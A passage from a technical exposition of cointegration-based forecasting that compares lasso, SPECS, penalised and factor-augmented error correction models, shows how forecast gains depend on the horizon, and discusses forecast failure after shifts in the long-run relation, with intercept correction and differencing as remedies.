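The lasso's poor forecasts may have another explanation. The outcome is the level of unemployment, and its best single predictor is last month's level, with a coefficient close to 1. The lasso shrinks that coefficient too, which could by itself make its forecasts worse than a no-change forecast. Re-estimating the lasso's selected model by least squares would remove this shrinkage, but the comparison doesn't include that method. The results are good evidence for using SCAD or MCP on persistent series, but weaker evidence that they forecast better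 because of cointegration.

### What carries over to the two-step method

The two-step method uses the lasso to explain the level of y, which trends. If the lasso dropped every candidate, the residual would be y, whose variance grows in proportion to n. The penalty on the coefficients needed to follow y grows no faster than √n, so in a long sample the lasso keeps enough series to track the trend. Chen and colleagues do not discuss two-step estimation, so what follows is an inference from their results.

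Suppose a single stochastic trend drives y and all the candidates, and each candidate equals that trend plus its own stationary noise. Then y is cointegrated with each candidate and with any weighted average of them. After standardisation, the lasso penalty is about the same for all averages with positive weights that add up to one, so the lasso can choose whichever fits best. If the candidates respond to the trend with different strengths, the same holds once the slopes are scaled to match.

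Weights with opposite signs are more expensive. Let the true relation be

y = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + u,

which is the same as x₁ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + u. The coefficients 1.5 and −0.5 carry twice the penalty of 1 and 0, although both pairs follow the trend equally well. If the trend has unit shocks, the noise in each candidate has variance 1 and λ is 0.15, the lasso cuts the coefficient on the difference from 0.5 to about 0.19 with 100 observations. From about 270 observations it is zero.

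This agrees with a general condition in the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper. The lasso is inconsistent if another set of coefficients follows the same trends and brings every non-zero coefficient on the cointegrated series closer to zero by at least a fixed proportion. Replacing 1.5 and −0.5 with 1 and 0 meets this condition, but no replacement for 0.6 and 0.4 does, because two positive weights cannot both fall and still add up to one.

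Omitting the difference x₁ − x₂ does limited damage to the forecast, because the estimated gap is still stationary and the equation does not pull y towards a false trend. But the gap now contains half of that difference, which adds 0.5 to its variance, so the second step will correct for movements that are not disequilibrium. A forecaster who suspects this can enter the lagged difference as a separate predictor in the second step. That is practical for one or two differences with a clear meaning, such as an interest-rate spread. Ten candidates have 45 pairwise differences, and including them all would bring back the original problem of too many variables.

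The first step is harder when there are several common trends, because the lasso must keep at least as many suitable series as there are trends in y. Otherwise, the gap will contain a random walk. The argument that the lasso will keep enough series assumes a long sample. In a 28-day window, leaving out a trend may increase the squared error by less than it reduces the penalty.

### SPECS

The Single-equation Penalized Error Correction Selector (SPECS) is the method of *An Automated Approach Towards Sparse Single-Equation Cointegration Modelling*. It estimates

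Δyₜ = δ′zₜ₋₁ + π′wₜ + μ₀ + τ₀(t − 1) + εₜ,

where zₜ₋₁ contains the lagged levels of all the series, including y, and wₜ contains the current changes in the other series and past changes in all of them. Its penalty has three parts:

λ_G‖δ‖ + λ_δ Σ ωᵢ|δᵢ| + λ_π Σ ωⱼ|πⱼ|.

The first part is a group penalty on ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients on the levels. It can set all these coefficients to zero together, which leaves a regression in changes when there is no evidence of a long-run relation. The other two parts select individual levels and changes. As in the adaptive lasso, the weights ω are larger for series with small first-round estimates. SPECS uses these weights to limit the excessive penalty on a relevant pair of levels.

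SPECS assumes that no series needs differencing more than once, that the coefficients are constant, and that only a few series matter for y. *An Automated Approach* also assumes that the shocks have no strong common factor. This assumption may fail when one event, such as a recession, hits every series at once.

If several long-run relations exist, δ estimates a weighted combination of them. The weights depend on how the series adjust and on how their shocks are correlated. This is not a problem for forecasting y, because the forecaster needs the combination that helps to predict y. But δ is a reliable estimate of a single long-run relation only if there is just one relation and only y adjusts to it.

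With y, ten candidates and one lag of the changes, the equation has 32 coefficients (11 on levels and 21 on changes), but a 28-day window leaves only 26 usable observations. SPECS can run with more coefficients than observations, but its weights are then only as reliable as the first-round estimates. Replacing least squares with ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, may not solve this, because Chen and colleagues say their argument against the lasso also applies to ridge regression.

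SPECS was also built for nowcasting, or estimating the current value of y before it is published, when current values of the other series are already available. Forecasts of future values have the usual problem that the other series' changes in the same period are not yet known.

### Penalised vector error correction models

A penalised VECM applies the same idea to a whole system. The drawback of forecasting every series jointly is the number of coefficients. *An Automated Approach* gives a minimum of 2Nr + N²p for a VECM with N series, r long-run relations and p lags of the changes. With 11 series, one relation and one lag, the minimum is 143.

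Wilms and Croux (2016) maximise the likelihood of a VECM minus penalties on the long-run relations, the short-run coefficients and the covariance structure of the shocks. They assume that most of these parameters are zero or close to it, so each relation involves only a few series. Their method forecast better than Johansen's, but *An Automated Approach* notes that it lacks theoretical results.

Liang and Schienle (2019) also estimate the number of long-run relations. In a VECM, an N × N matrix αβ′ multiplies the lagged levels, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of these relations. They factor a first estimate of this matrix into an orthogonal matrix Q and a triangular matrix R. If there are r relations, all but r rows of R should be close to zero when the series are suitably ordered. A group penalty sets those rows exactly to zero, and the number of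 nonzero rows left is the estimate of r.

This method has theoretical support even when the number of series grows with the sample. However, it starts from a least-squares estimate of the full system, which, according to *An Automated Approach*, rules out data sets in which the number of series is close to or above the number of observations. It would suit twenty years of monthly data on 15 series, but not a few weeks of daily data on the same series. The method also estimates the long-run and short-run coefficients one after the other.

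### Factor-augmented error correction

Anindya Banerjee, Massimiliano Marcellino and Igor Masten avoid selection altogether. Their factor-augmented error correction model first summarises the candidates in a few common factors, then uses those factors in an ordinary VECM. The starting point is a representation that Smeekes and Wijler set out in their review, in which each series i is

zᵢₜ = μᵢ + τᵢt + λᵢ′fₜ + uᵢₜ.

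Here f contains the common factors, λᵢ measures how strongly series i responds to them, and u is the part specific to that series. When the factors have unit roots and the specific parts are stationary, the factors are the common stochastic trends of the cointegrated series.

The forecaster estimates f by principal components, which are the weighted combinations of the series that capture the most shared variation. With one factor, the equation for y is then

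Δyₜ = c + γ(yₜ₋₁ − θfₜ₋₁) + past changes in y and f + eₜ.

A matching equation for Δfₜ forecasts the factor. A factor model in changes alone would omit the gap between y and the factor.

Cointegration among the candidates helps because it means they contain repeated measurements of the same trends. If ten candidates each equal the same trend plus independent noise of variance 1, the noise in their average has variance 0.1. A gap based on a single candidate contains all of that candidate's noise, which moves the estimate of γ closer to zero.

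The method assumes that a few factors account for most of the co-movement and that the series respond to them in a stable way. The part of y that the factors don't explain must also be stationary. If it has a unit root, y and the factors drift apart, and the correction term pulls the forecast toward a relationship that doesn't hold. Averaging the candidates may also remove a difference between two of them that helps to predict y, so a candidate with its own distinct link to y should enter the VECM as a separate series.

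Good factor estimates require many series and enough observations to separate shared from specific movements. The second stage needs much less data because, with one factor and one lag of the changes, each equation has only four coefficients: a constant, the adjustment coefficient and two short-run effects. If the candidates share one trend, this model is therefore easier to fit in a 28-day window than SPECS or a penalised VECM.

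## How the gain over extrapolation depends on the horizon

The equilibrium gap's value for forecasting depends on the horizon, however a forecaster estimates the gap. A gap that closes by a fifth each day barely changes tomorrow's forecast but changes next week's a good deal. Much further ahead, the gap has closed and unpredictable shocks cause most of the forecast error. A small model with known coefficients shows how large the gain is at each horizon.

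### Error variance with known coefficients

Let x be a random walk whose shocks have variance s. Let y = x + z, where the gap z is independent of x and has variance v. On average, a share ρ of the gap remains after one period. Only y adjusts, so γ = ρ − 1.

The no-change forecast of y is its current value, xₜ + zₜ. The error after h periods is the sum of h shocks to x plus the change in the gap. The correlation between the gap now and the gap h periods later is ρʰ, so the error variance is

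hs + 2v(1 − ρʰ).

The error correction forecast is xₜ + ρʰzₜ. Its error contains the same shocks to x, but otherwise only the unpredictable part of the future gap, so the variance is

hs + v(1 − ρ²ʰ).

Using the gap reduces the variance by v(1 − ρʰ)². The table shows the results for s = 1, v = 4 and ρ = 0.8, and includes the best possible forecast from the past of y alone.

| Periods ahead | Error variance, no change | Error variance, best univariate model | Error variance, error correction | Error ratio against no change | Error ratio against univariate model |
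|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4.88 | 4.75 | 4.36 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8.72 | 8.37 | 7.33 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 14.66 | 13.97 | 11.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 27.91 | 26.93 | 24.00 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 58.00 | 57.00 | 54.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

At short horizons, the share of the gap that closes is roughly proportional to h, so the saving grows roughly with h². The error variance grows only about in proportion to h, so the ratio falls. At longer horizons, the saving levels off at v, which is 4 here, while each further period adds another shock to the errors of both forecasts. The ratio is lowest at eight periods and then climbs back towards one. Even without shocks to x, the ratio would be (1 + ρʰ)/2, so it can never fall below 0.5.

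A well-fitted univariate model narrows the gain because the past of y contains some information about the gap. After a sudden jump in y, part of the jump is probably a gap that will close. The best univariate model in this example is

Δyₜ = 0.8Δyₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.875eₜ₋₁,

which an autoregression in changes with enough lags can approximate. Past values of y account for a quarter of the variance of the gap, so the univariate model achieves a quarter of the saving at every horizon. An error correction model that beats only the no-change forecast may therefore owe some of its success to information that was already in y.

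### The cost of estimated coefficients

A real forecaster has to estimate the coefficients. Each coefficient in a least-squares regression raises the one-period error variance by roughly σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the regression error and n is the number of observations. If the equation has a constant, the gap and one past change in each series, estimation adds about 4 × 2.44/n to the error variance. This is smaller than the one-period reduction of 0.16 only if the sample has more than 61 observations.

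Uncertainty about γ matters less at longer horizons. With 50 observations, it cancels about 30 per cent of the reduction in error variance one period ahead and 5 per cent eight periods ahead. Uncertainty about the drift matters more at longer horizons, because the same error enters the forecast in every period and adds about h²s/n to the error variance. With a 28-day window, this adds 7 at a horizon of 14 days, while using the gap reduces the variance by only 3.7. If the true drift is zero, the error correction forecast then has an error variance of 25.0, compared with 21.6 for a no-change forecast. A random walk with an estimated drift has the same problem, so the comparison with that benchmark hardly changes.

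### Engle and Yoo's simulation

The fading gain seems to contradict a well-known simulation that Robert Engle and Byung Sam Yoo published in 1987. They generated two cointegrated series and compared a two-step error correction model with an unrestricted VAR in levels, using one lag. Gardeazabal and Regúlez (1992) report that the error correction model had the lower mean squared error at horizons of six periods or more, while the VAR did better at shorter ones. Many economists concluded that cointegration is most useful for long-range forecasts.

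Christoffersen and Diebold argue that Engle and Yoo misread their result. The error correction model imposed unit roots and cointegration, which the VAR in levels did not, and the unit roots explain the long-horizon advantage. Least squares tends to underestimate the persistence of a unit-root series, so the estimated VAR's forecasts revert towards a mean that the series does not have.

A random walk with 100 observations shows how this error grows. Suppose the forecaster estimates that the series keeps 95 per cent of its distance from the mean each period, when it actually keeps all of it. The forecast moves 5 per cent of the way to the sample mean after one period and 64 per cent after 20. Because a random walk typically ends far from its sample mean, this movement raises the error variance by about 8 per cent at one period and 69 per cent at 20.

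To test their explanation, Christoffersen and Diebold generated 4,000 samples of 100 observations from a similar two-series system. They fixed the long-run relation at its true value and estimated the other coefficients. The VAR in levels again did worse as the horizon grew. But a VAR in changes, which imposes unit roots and ignores the gap, was as accurate as the error correction model at long horizons. Engle and Yoo's long-horizon result therefore supports differencing, an advantage the no-change and drift forecasts already have.

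Simulations of larger systems support this reading. *Levels, Differences and ECMs* (Allen and Fildes, 2004) reviews work by Reinsel and Ahn (1992) and by Lin and Tsay (1996) on four series with two long-run relations. Imposing one unit root too many did little harm, and less than imposing one too few. But in clearly stationary systems, any false unit root made the forecasts worse at every horizon.

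Brandner and Kunst (1990), in *Forecasting vector autoregressions*, found a similar asymmetry with three series. Models with too few long-run relations forecast only slightly worse than the correct model, even at long horizons, and considerably better than models with too many. For a gap of a given size, leaving out a true relation and imposing a false one caused errors of about the same size. But the gap from a false relation is a random walk, which usually grows larger than a stationary gap, so imposing one tends to cause larger errors. At long horizons, this favours leaving out a relation when the evidence is evenly balanced.

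### Levels, changes and gaps

The measured performance of an error correction model also depends on which quantity the forecaster evaluates. Clements and Hendry (1995), in *Forecasting in cointegrated systems*, derived large-sample forecast error variances for levels, changes and cointegrated combinations, and ran small-sample simulations for all three. They used essentially Engle and Yoo's two-series model, with horizons up to 20 periods.

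Siliverstovs, Engsted and Haldrup (2002), in *Long-run forecasting in multicointegrated systems*, summarise the finding that, for forecasts of changes, the error correction model was more accurate than a VAR in changes only at the shortest horizons, even though it was the correct model. Allen and Fildes add that the VAR in changes also forecast changes better than the VAR in levels did.

The two-series example shows why the rankings differ. The table compares error correction with the no-change forecast, using the same coefficients as before. The no-change forecast holds y and x, and therefore the gap, at their current values.

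| Periods ahead | Error ratio for the level of y | Error ratio for the one-period change in y | Error ratio for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The change between periods seven and eight depends only on the small part of today's gap that remains by then, so its ratio quickly approaches one. The level in period eight includes all the adjustment since today, so the gain accumulates. Forecast errors for the gap exclude the shocks to x, which cancel between the two series. These shocks therefore don't reduce the gain at long horizons, and the error correction forecast of the gap ends up with half the error variance of the no-change forecast.

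One method can have a lower mean squared error than another on levels but a higher one on changes, even though a forecast of levels implies a forecast of changes. Mean squared error on levels is computed separately at each horizon, so it doesn't reflect how errors at successive horizons are correlated. The error in a change is the difference between two successive errors in levels, so its mean square also depends on that correlation. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, had already shown that such reversals are possible and proposed a measure that avoids them.

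Their measure of accuracy stacks the errors for every series and horizon in one column and takes the determinant of the matrix of average squares and cross-products. *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations* (Hendry and Martinez, 2016) explains why the ranking is the same for levels and changes. Converting the errors from one to the other multiplies the column by a matrix whose determinant is one, which leaves the measure unchanged.

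Estimating the determinant takes a lot of data. With two series and 20 horizons, the matrix has 40 rows, and its determinant is zero unless the forecaster has at least 40 forecast errors for each series at each horizon. Hendry and Martinez developed an estimator for cases with fewer errors.

In 1993, Engle raised the more basic objection that the measure gives too much weight to one-period errors. These errors alone determine the ranking when the coefficients are known and the error variance is constant. Clements and Hendry replied that this no longer holds when the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients. Even so, a single number for all horizons cannot show at which horizon the gain from the gap is largest. *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* argues that keeping the same ranking across transformations is only one criterion for a good measure,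 and that mean squared error was a poor starting point.

The choice is simpler for most forecasters because they know which quantity and horizon they need, and the evaluation should use those. For example, someone planning hospital capacity needs the number of patients, while someone setting next quarter's production may need the change in sales.

### Christoffersen and Diebold's result

Christoffersen and Diebold proved that the gain for levels also fades in any cointegrated system, with two series or more, when the benchmark is a correctly specified univariate model for each series rather than a no-change forecast. They measure accuracy by the sum of the series' mean squared errors, as is usual for a system. At long horizons, the univariate error equals the system's error plus a stationary term that comes from information the univariate models lack. The variance of this term stays constant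 as the horizon grows, while the variance of the system's error grows without limit, so the ratio of the two sums approaches one.

They illustrate this with their example of a random walk and a noisy copy of it, in which the noise and the shocks to x each have a variance of 1. One period ahead, the error correction system's total error variance is 17 per cent lower than the univariate models'. The advantage falls to 3 per cent at ten periods and 0.6 per cent at 50. The advantage is largest in the first period because the gap closes at once. The hump in the earlier table appears only when adjustment is gradual.

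Imposing cointegration keeps the forecasts consistent with one another. In the same example, the error correction forecasts of x and y are equal at every horizon, as the long-run relation implies. The univariate forecasts usually differ by an amount that depends on today's data and is the same at every horizon. This difference averages zero over many forecasts, so the univariate forecasts do not drift apart without limit. But when they are used to forecast the gap between x and y, the error variance is 1.618 at every horizon, compared with 1 for the error correction forecasts. This matters to someone who uses the forecasts together, for instance to calculate a saving rate from forecasts of income and consumption.

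Christoffersen and Diebold therefore proposed a measure that adds the mean squared errors for the gap and for the one-period change in x. On this measure, the system's error is 24 per cent lower at every horizon in their example. All of the improvement comes from the gap, because both methods forecast x equally well. The change of measure doesn't help a user who needs only the level of y. The measure also requires a known long-run relation, which theory can sometimes supply. Christoffersen and Diebold describe their measure as one of many possibilities.

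Christoffersen and Diebold's negative result concerns relative accuracy. They acknowledge that the difference in error does not disappear as the horizon grows, but point out that it becomes negligible compared with the total error. In the first table, error correction still saves 4 units of error variance at 50 periods, more than at eight. A user whose losses are proportional to squared error would benefit equally from each unit saved at either horizon. In a test on real data, though, a saving of 4 out of 58 would be hard to tell from chance.

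### Later evidence and stock variables

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In simulations with estimated coefficients, *A comparison of forecasting performance between ECM and the difference ARX model* found that a single error correction equation beat a regression in changes at short horizons but not at long ones. Allen and Fildes caution that most of the earlier simulations used very simple systems with constant coefficients, and that many assumed the correct number of lags. Constant coefficients particularly favour an error correction model, since a shift in the long-run relation can make the gap from it misleading. Allen and Fildes also report that choosing correctly between logarithms and raw values affected accuracy much more than imposing the right number of unit roots.

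Siliverstovs and colleagues found an exception for stocks that accumulate the difference between two flows, as inventories accumulate the difference between production and sales. If firms keep inventories in proportion to sales, the system has a second long-run relation, between a stock and a flow. At long horizons, the system forecasts of the levels of production and sales were again no better than univariate forecasts. But when the accuracy measure included errors in the relation between inventories and sales, the system's advantage kept growing with the horizon. Small errors in the forecast gap between production and sales add up in the implied stock of inventories, and only the system forecast corrects for this.

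### What a forecaster can estimate beforehand

A forecaster can estimate the likely gain before running a full out-of-sample test. The first quantity to look at is today's gap. For a particular gap zₜ, the saving over the no-change forecast is

(1 − ρʰ)²zₜ².

In the example, the gap has a standard deviation of 2. At eight periods ahead, the expected error ratio is 0.94 for a gap of 1, 0.81 for a gap of 2 and 0.52 for a gap of 4. With no gap, the two forecasts are identical. The worked forecast near the start had a gap of more than five standard deviations, so its advantage over constant drift was far larger than a forecaster should normally expect.

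The speed of adjustment and the noise in the common trend determine the best horizon and the size of the average gain. The variance of the gap is 4 throughout the table.

| Variance of shocks to x | Share of the gap left after one period | Best horizon against no change | Error ratio against no change | Error ratio against best univariate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
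| 1 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 28 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Fast adjustment and a smooth common trend both increase the error correction model's advantage over a no-change forecast. But a smooth trend also makes the gap easier to infer from the past of y, so much of that advantage disappears against a good univariate model. In the first row, the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

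The variance of the first-step residual estimates v, and the residual's correlation with its own previous value estimates ρ. If x does not respond to the gap, the variance of its one-period changes estimates s. If x does respond, a better estimate of s is the variance of its changes over a long span, divided by the length of the span.

Short samples lead forecasters to overestimate the saving, because the estimate of ρ from n observations is on average too low by about (1 + 3ρ)/n. When ρ is 0.8 and n is 28, this bias is about 0.12. A forecaster who uses 0.68 instead of 0.8 will expect a one-period saving about 2.6 times the true one.

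Sample length also determines how large the gap must be before it is worth using. With 28 observations, uncertainty about γ cancels just over half of the one-period reduction in error variance. Estimating a constant and the coefficients on two past changes adds another 0.26 to the error variance. One period ahead, the error correction forecast then beats a no-change forecast only if the gap is larger than about 3.8, or 1.9 standard deviations, which happens on about one date in 17. Eight periods ahead, the threshold is about 1.9, or just under one standard deviation, ignoring the error added by the past changes. Most of that threshold comes from estimating the drift, so a forecaster with good reason to set the drift to zero can use much smaller gaps.

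## What happens when the long-run relation shifts

The gains calculated so far assume that the long-run relation stays as it was in the estimation sample. A new law, a new product or a change in people's habits can shift it. A forecaster who keeps using the old relation then mistakes a permanent change for a temporary gap, and wrongly forecasts that the series will return to the old relation.

### The bias after a shift

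Take the two-series example again, in which x is a random walk, y = x + z, and only y adjusts. Suppose the mean of the gap z moves from 0 to δ, and the gap has had time to settle around its new mean. Its expected value h periods ahead is δ + ρʰ(zₜ − δ), but the old equation still gives ρʰzₜ. The forecast of y is therefore too low on average by

δ(1 − ρʰ).

A no-change forecast has no such bias, because the gap is now above its new mean about as often as below it.

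The table uses δ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.8. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 around its mean, and the shocks to x have a standard deviation of 0.025. These are the same proportions as in the previous section, so the error ratios without a shift are also the same.

| Periods ahead | Average error after the shift | Error ratio against no change, without a shift | Error ratio against no change, after the shift |
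|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 0.81 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.86 | 1.42 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.93 | 1.21 |

After the shift, error correction's 19 per cent gain over the no-change forecast at eight periods becomes a 57 per cent loss. Using the gap removes v(1 − ρʰ)² of error variance, but the bias adds δ²(1 − ρʰ)² to the mean squared error, where v is the variance of the gap and δ is the size of the shift. Both terms contain the factor (1 − ρʰ)², so at every horizon error correction beats no change if the shift is smaller than one standard deviation of the gap and loses if it is larger. The shift here is two standard deviations, so the bias adds four times as much error as using the gap removes. Over a long record, the two methods would tie if a quarter of the forecast dates followed such a shift.

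If the shift happens just after the forecast date, both methods miss it and have the same bias. For a forecast made j periods after the shift, the no-change bias is δρʲ(1 − ρʰ), which shrinks by a fifth each period. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, shows that the error correction bias instead stays the same at every later forecast date until the forecaster changes the equation.

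The forecasts can even have the wrong sign. Five periods after the shift, the gap has risen to 0.067 on its way to 0.10. In the next period, y will on average rise by another 0.007 relative to x, but the old equation forecasts a fall of 0.013.

A shift in the long-run relation biases forecasts of growth less than forecasts of levels, because errors in growth add up in the level. The bias in forecast one-period growth falls from 0.020 for the first period ahead to 0.004 for the eighth.

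### Clements and Hendry's account of forecast failure

Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that shifts of this kind are the main cause of forecast failure. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine possible sources of forecast error. Six arise because the intercepts and trends, or the coefficients on other variables, can shift, be misspecified or be poorly estimated. The other three are data errors, changes in the error variance and the accumulation of shocks over the horizon. They conclude from theory, simulations and past forecasts that shifts in intercepts and trends do the most harm. An omitted trend or a data error at the forecast date can do similar damage if it has the same effect as such a shift.

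The reason is easiest to see when the equation has the form

Δyₜ = g + γ(zₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ,

where g is average growth and μ is the mean gap. If γ changes from −0.2 to −0.1, the forecasts become less accurate but stay unbiased, because the term it multiplies averages zero. If μ moves by δ, every one-period forecast is wrong by γδ in the same direction. Leaving out a relevant variable that averages zero also raises the error variance without causing a bias. This is why simple extrapolation, which uses very little information, can beat a well-specified model after a shift.

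Shifts in the equilibrium mean, μ, also tend to be larger than shifts in the growth rate, g. Hendry takes 1.5 per cent as a typical standard deviation for the errors of a quarterly equation. Doubling annual growth from 2.5 to 5 per cent would be a dramatic change, but it would add only 0.6 per cent a quarter, or 0.4 standard deviations. He considers shifts in μ of three to ten standard deviations feasible.

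A change in growth still matters at long horizons, because its effect on the level grows without limit. From the 17th quarter on, an unnoticed change in growth of 0.6 per cent a quarter causes a larger error than the 0.10 shift in the table. A constant-drift forecast has the same problem, so it is not specific to error correction. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, kept forecasting a return to the pre-2008 growth rate of productivity long after that growth had stopped. The Economics Observatory calls the resulting chart a "hedgehog graph", because the successive forecasts stick out in the same direction, like spines.

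Hendry and Clements find support for their account in forecasting competitions, where simple methods often beat econometric models. They attribute this to the methods' adaptability rather than their simplicity, since a fitted linear trend is just as simple but forecasts badly. They also cite a 1999 comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen, in which simple extrapolations beat the Norwegian central bank's model up to four quarters ahead but lost to it at 12 quarters. Their explanation is that the extrapolations were less biased but noisier, and the noise grew with the horizon.

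After the long-run relation shifts, the error correction term moves forecasts towards the wrong equilibrium and so creates errors. For this reason, *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) replaced the name "error correction" with "equilibrium correction". Much of the later literature uses the new name for the same equation.

### Intercept correction

An intercept correction adds the equation's recent error to its forecasts. In the example, the old equation underestimates growth by 0.02 in every period after the shift. Adding 0.02 to each period's forecast growth removes the bias at every horizon. Adding it to the first period's forecast growth alone removes only 0.004 of the 0.083 bias eight periods ahead.

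The forecaster has to estimate the 0.02 from the latest residual or from an average of the last k. Those residuals also contain random shocks. Using one residual doubles the error variance of a one-period forecast, while averaging four adds only a quarter. With an error variance of σ², the correction improves the forecasts if

k > σ²/(γδ)².

Here σ is 0.039, so the forecaster needs at least four residuals, all from after the shift.

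Clements and Hendry tested the method on a VECM of British earnings, prices and unemployment. They estimated it on data up to 1979 and forecast from 1980 to early 1993, a period that included a deep recession and a change of government policy. One quarter ahead, the model overestimated earnings growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Removing the gap terms reduced this to 0.4 points and reduced the standard deviation of the errors for price growth from 1.4 to 0.8 points. The gap terms were significant in the estimation sample, so the model's good fit there did not show that they would worsen the forecasts.

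The next table shows root mean squared errors for the level of earnings, in per cent, calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

| Quarters ahead | VECM | VECM plus latest residual | VECM plus average of four residuals | VAR in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

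Correcting with the average of four residuals improved the forecasts at every horizon. Using the latest residual alone helped for a year but made the forecasts worse at eight and 12 quarters, because its noise accumulated. The better correction only matched the VAR in changes at four quarters and was less accurate after that. Corrections to all three equations did better on a measure that adds the squared errors for the three series, and were more accurate than the VAR in changes up to ten quarters ahead.

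### Differencing the model

Hendry's alternative is to difference the whole error correction equation. The forecast becomes

Δyₜ₊₁ = Δyₜ + γ(zₜ − zₜ₋₁).

Differencing the error correction model removes average growth and the mean gap from the forecast, so a past shift in either no longer causes a lasting bias. One period ahead, the new forecast equals the original model's forecast plus that model's latest residual. This is the same forecast that a single-residual intercept correction gives, and it has the same doubled error variance.

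At longer horizons it matters which equations the forecaster differences. If she also differences the equation for x, the forecast extends the latest change in x indefinitely. In the example, this raises the error variance at horizon h by h² times the variance of the shocks to x. Eight periods ahead, the increase is more than five times the error variance of the ordinary forecast without a shift. A forecaster who thinks only the relation has moved should difference only the equation for y.

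Hendry tested the method on British M1, a narrow measure of money, using an equation that took a market interest rate as the cost of holding money. The Banking Act of 1984 then allowed banks to pay interest on cheque accounts, which made holding money much cheaper. The equation forecast a large fall in real money while real money was in its largest sustained rise on record. The equilibrium had moved by about 0.5 in logs relative to the old equation. With an adjustment coefficient of −0.1, the expected bias was 5 per cent a quarter, and the actual average error was 4.4 per cent.

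The table gives errors for 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of real money growth from mid-1984 to mid-1989, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction, old interest cost | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| The same equation, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Latest change repeated | 0.0 | 2.25 |
| Average of the last four changes | −0.07 | 1.8 |
| Error correction, correct interest cost | 0.06 | 1.14 |
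| The same equation, differenced | 0.05 | 1.79 |

Differencing removed most of the failure, but the average of the last four changes did equally well without using any long-run relation. In the last two rows, differencing an equation that didn't need it made the error 57 per cent larger.

The equation with the correct interest cost has an unfair advantage, because all the error correction forecasts used actual current interest rates and inflation. When Hendry forecast those too, the equation's error rose from 1.14 to 1.59, not far below the simple average's 1.8. The shift was also unusually large, so the test provides little evidence about the value of differencing after a modest shift.

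### Estimating the new mean from recent data

Differencing is so noisy because it replaces the mean gap with a single past observation. In 2022 Andrew Martinez, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry proposed smooth robust forecasts, which replace such noisy estimates with smoother ones. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that such smoothing can beat simple extrapolation at short and long horizons while keeping the economic relation in the model.

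The simplest version estimates μ as the average of the last m gaps. With m = 1, the estimated mean is the current gap, so the correction term is zero and the result is a no-change forecast. With m equal to the full sample, the result is the ordinary error correction forecast. With values in between, the forecast adapts to a shift and still uses part of the information in the gap.

In the example, the error variance of each method exceeds that of the best possible forecast by (1 − ρʰ)² times a constant. The table gives each method's constant as a multiple of the variance of the gap. These values hold when all the averaged observations come from after the shift, the gap has settled, and the forecaster knows γ.

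| Method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Old mean, no shift | 0 |
| Old mean, after a shift of 0.10 | 4.0 |
| No change | 1.0 |
| Intercept correction, latest residual | 15.3 |
| Intercept correction, average of 16 residuals | 0.95 |
| Average of the last 10 gaps | 0.54 |
| Average of the last 20 gaps | 0.35 |
| Average of the last 40 gaps | 0.20 |

A single-residual correction is far worse here than leaving the bias uncorrected. Averaging gaps is less noisy, partly because the residuals also contain the shocks to x. Averaging 20 gaps keeps 65 per cent of the original gain over a no-change forecast. However, residuals reflect the full shift at once, while the gap takes five periods to reflect two-thirds of it.

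A window that reaches back before the shift includes gaps around the old mean. If ten periods have passed since the shift, extending the window from 10 to 15 periods raises the excess error from 0.54 to 0.87 for the shift of 0.10. For a shift of half that size, the two windows are about equally good, and for a smaller shift the longer window is better, even though it includes data from before the shift.

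Exponential weights avoid choosing a cut-off. If each gap gets 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, 35 per cent of the shift is still missing from the estimated mean after ten periods and 12 per cent after 20. The excess errors are then 0.81 and 0.38, respectively. With a smaller factor, the estimate adapts faster but is noisier.

Re-estimating the entire equation on an expanding sample shrinks the estimate of γ toward zero. If half the sample comes from after the shift and the forecaster still assumes one mean, the gap appears to have twice its true variance. Much of that variation never closes, so the estimate falls from −0.2 to about −0.1. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, found that the estimate for British M1 also halved, from −0.10 before the Banking Act to −0.05 in the full sample. The forecasts improve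 because the equation moves closer to a regression in changes, but it also becomes less able to correct genuine gaps.

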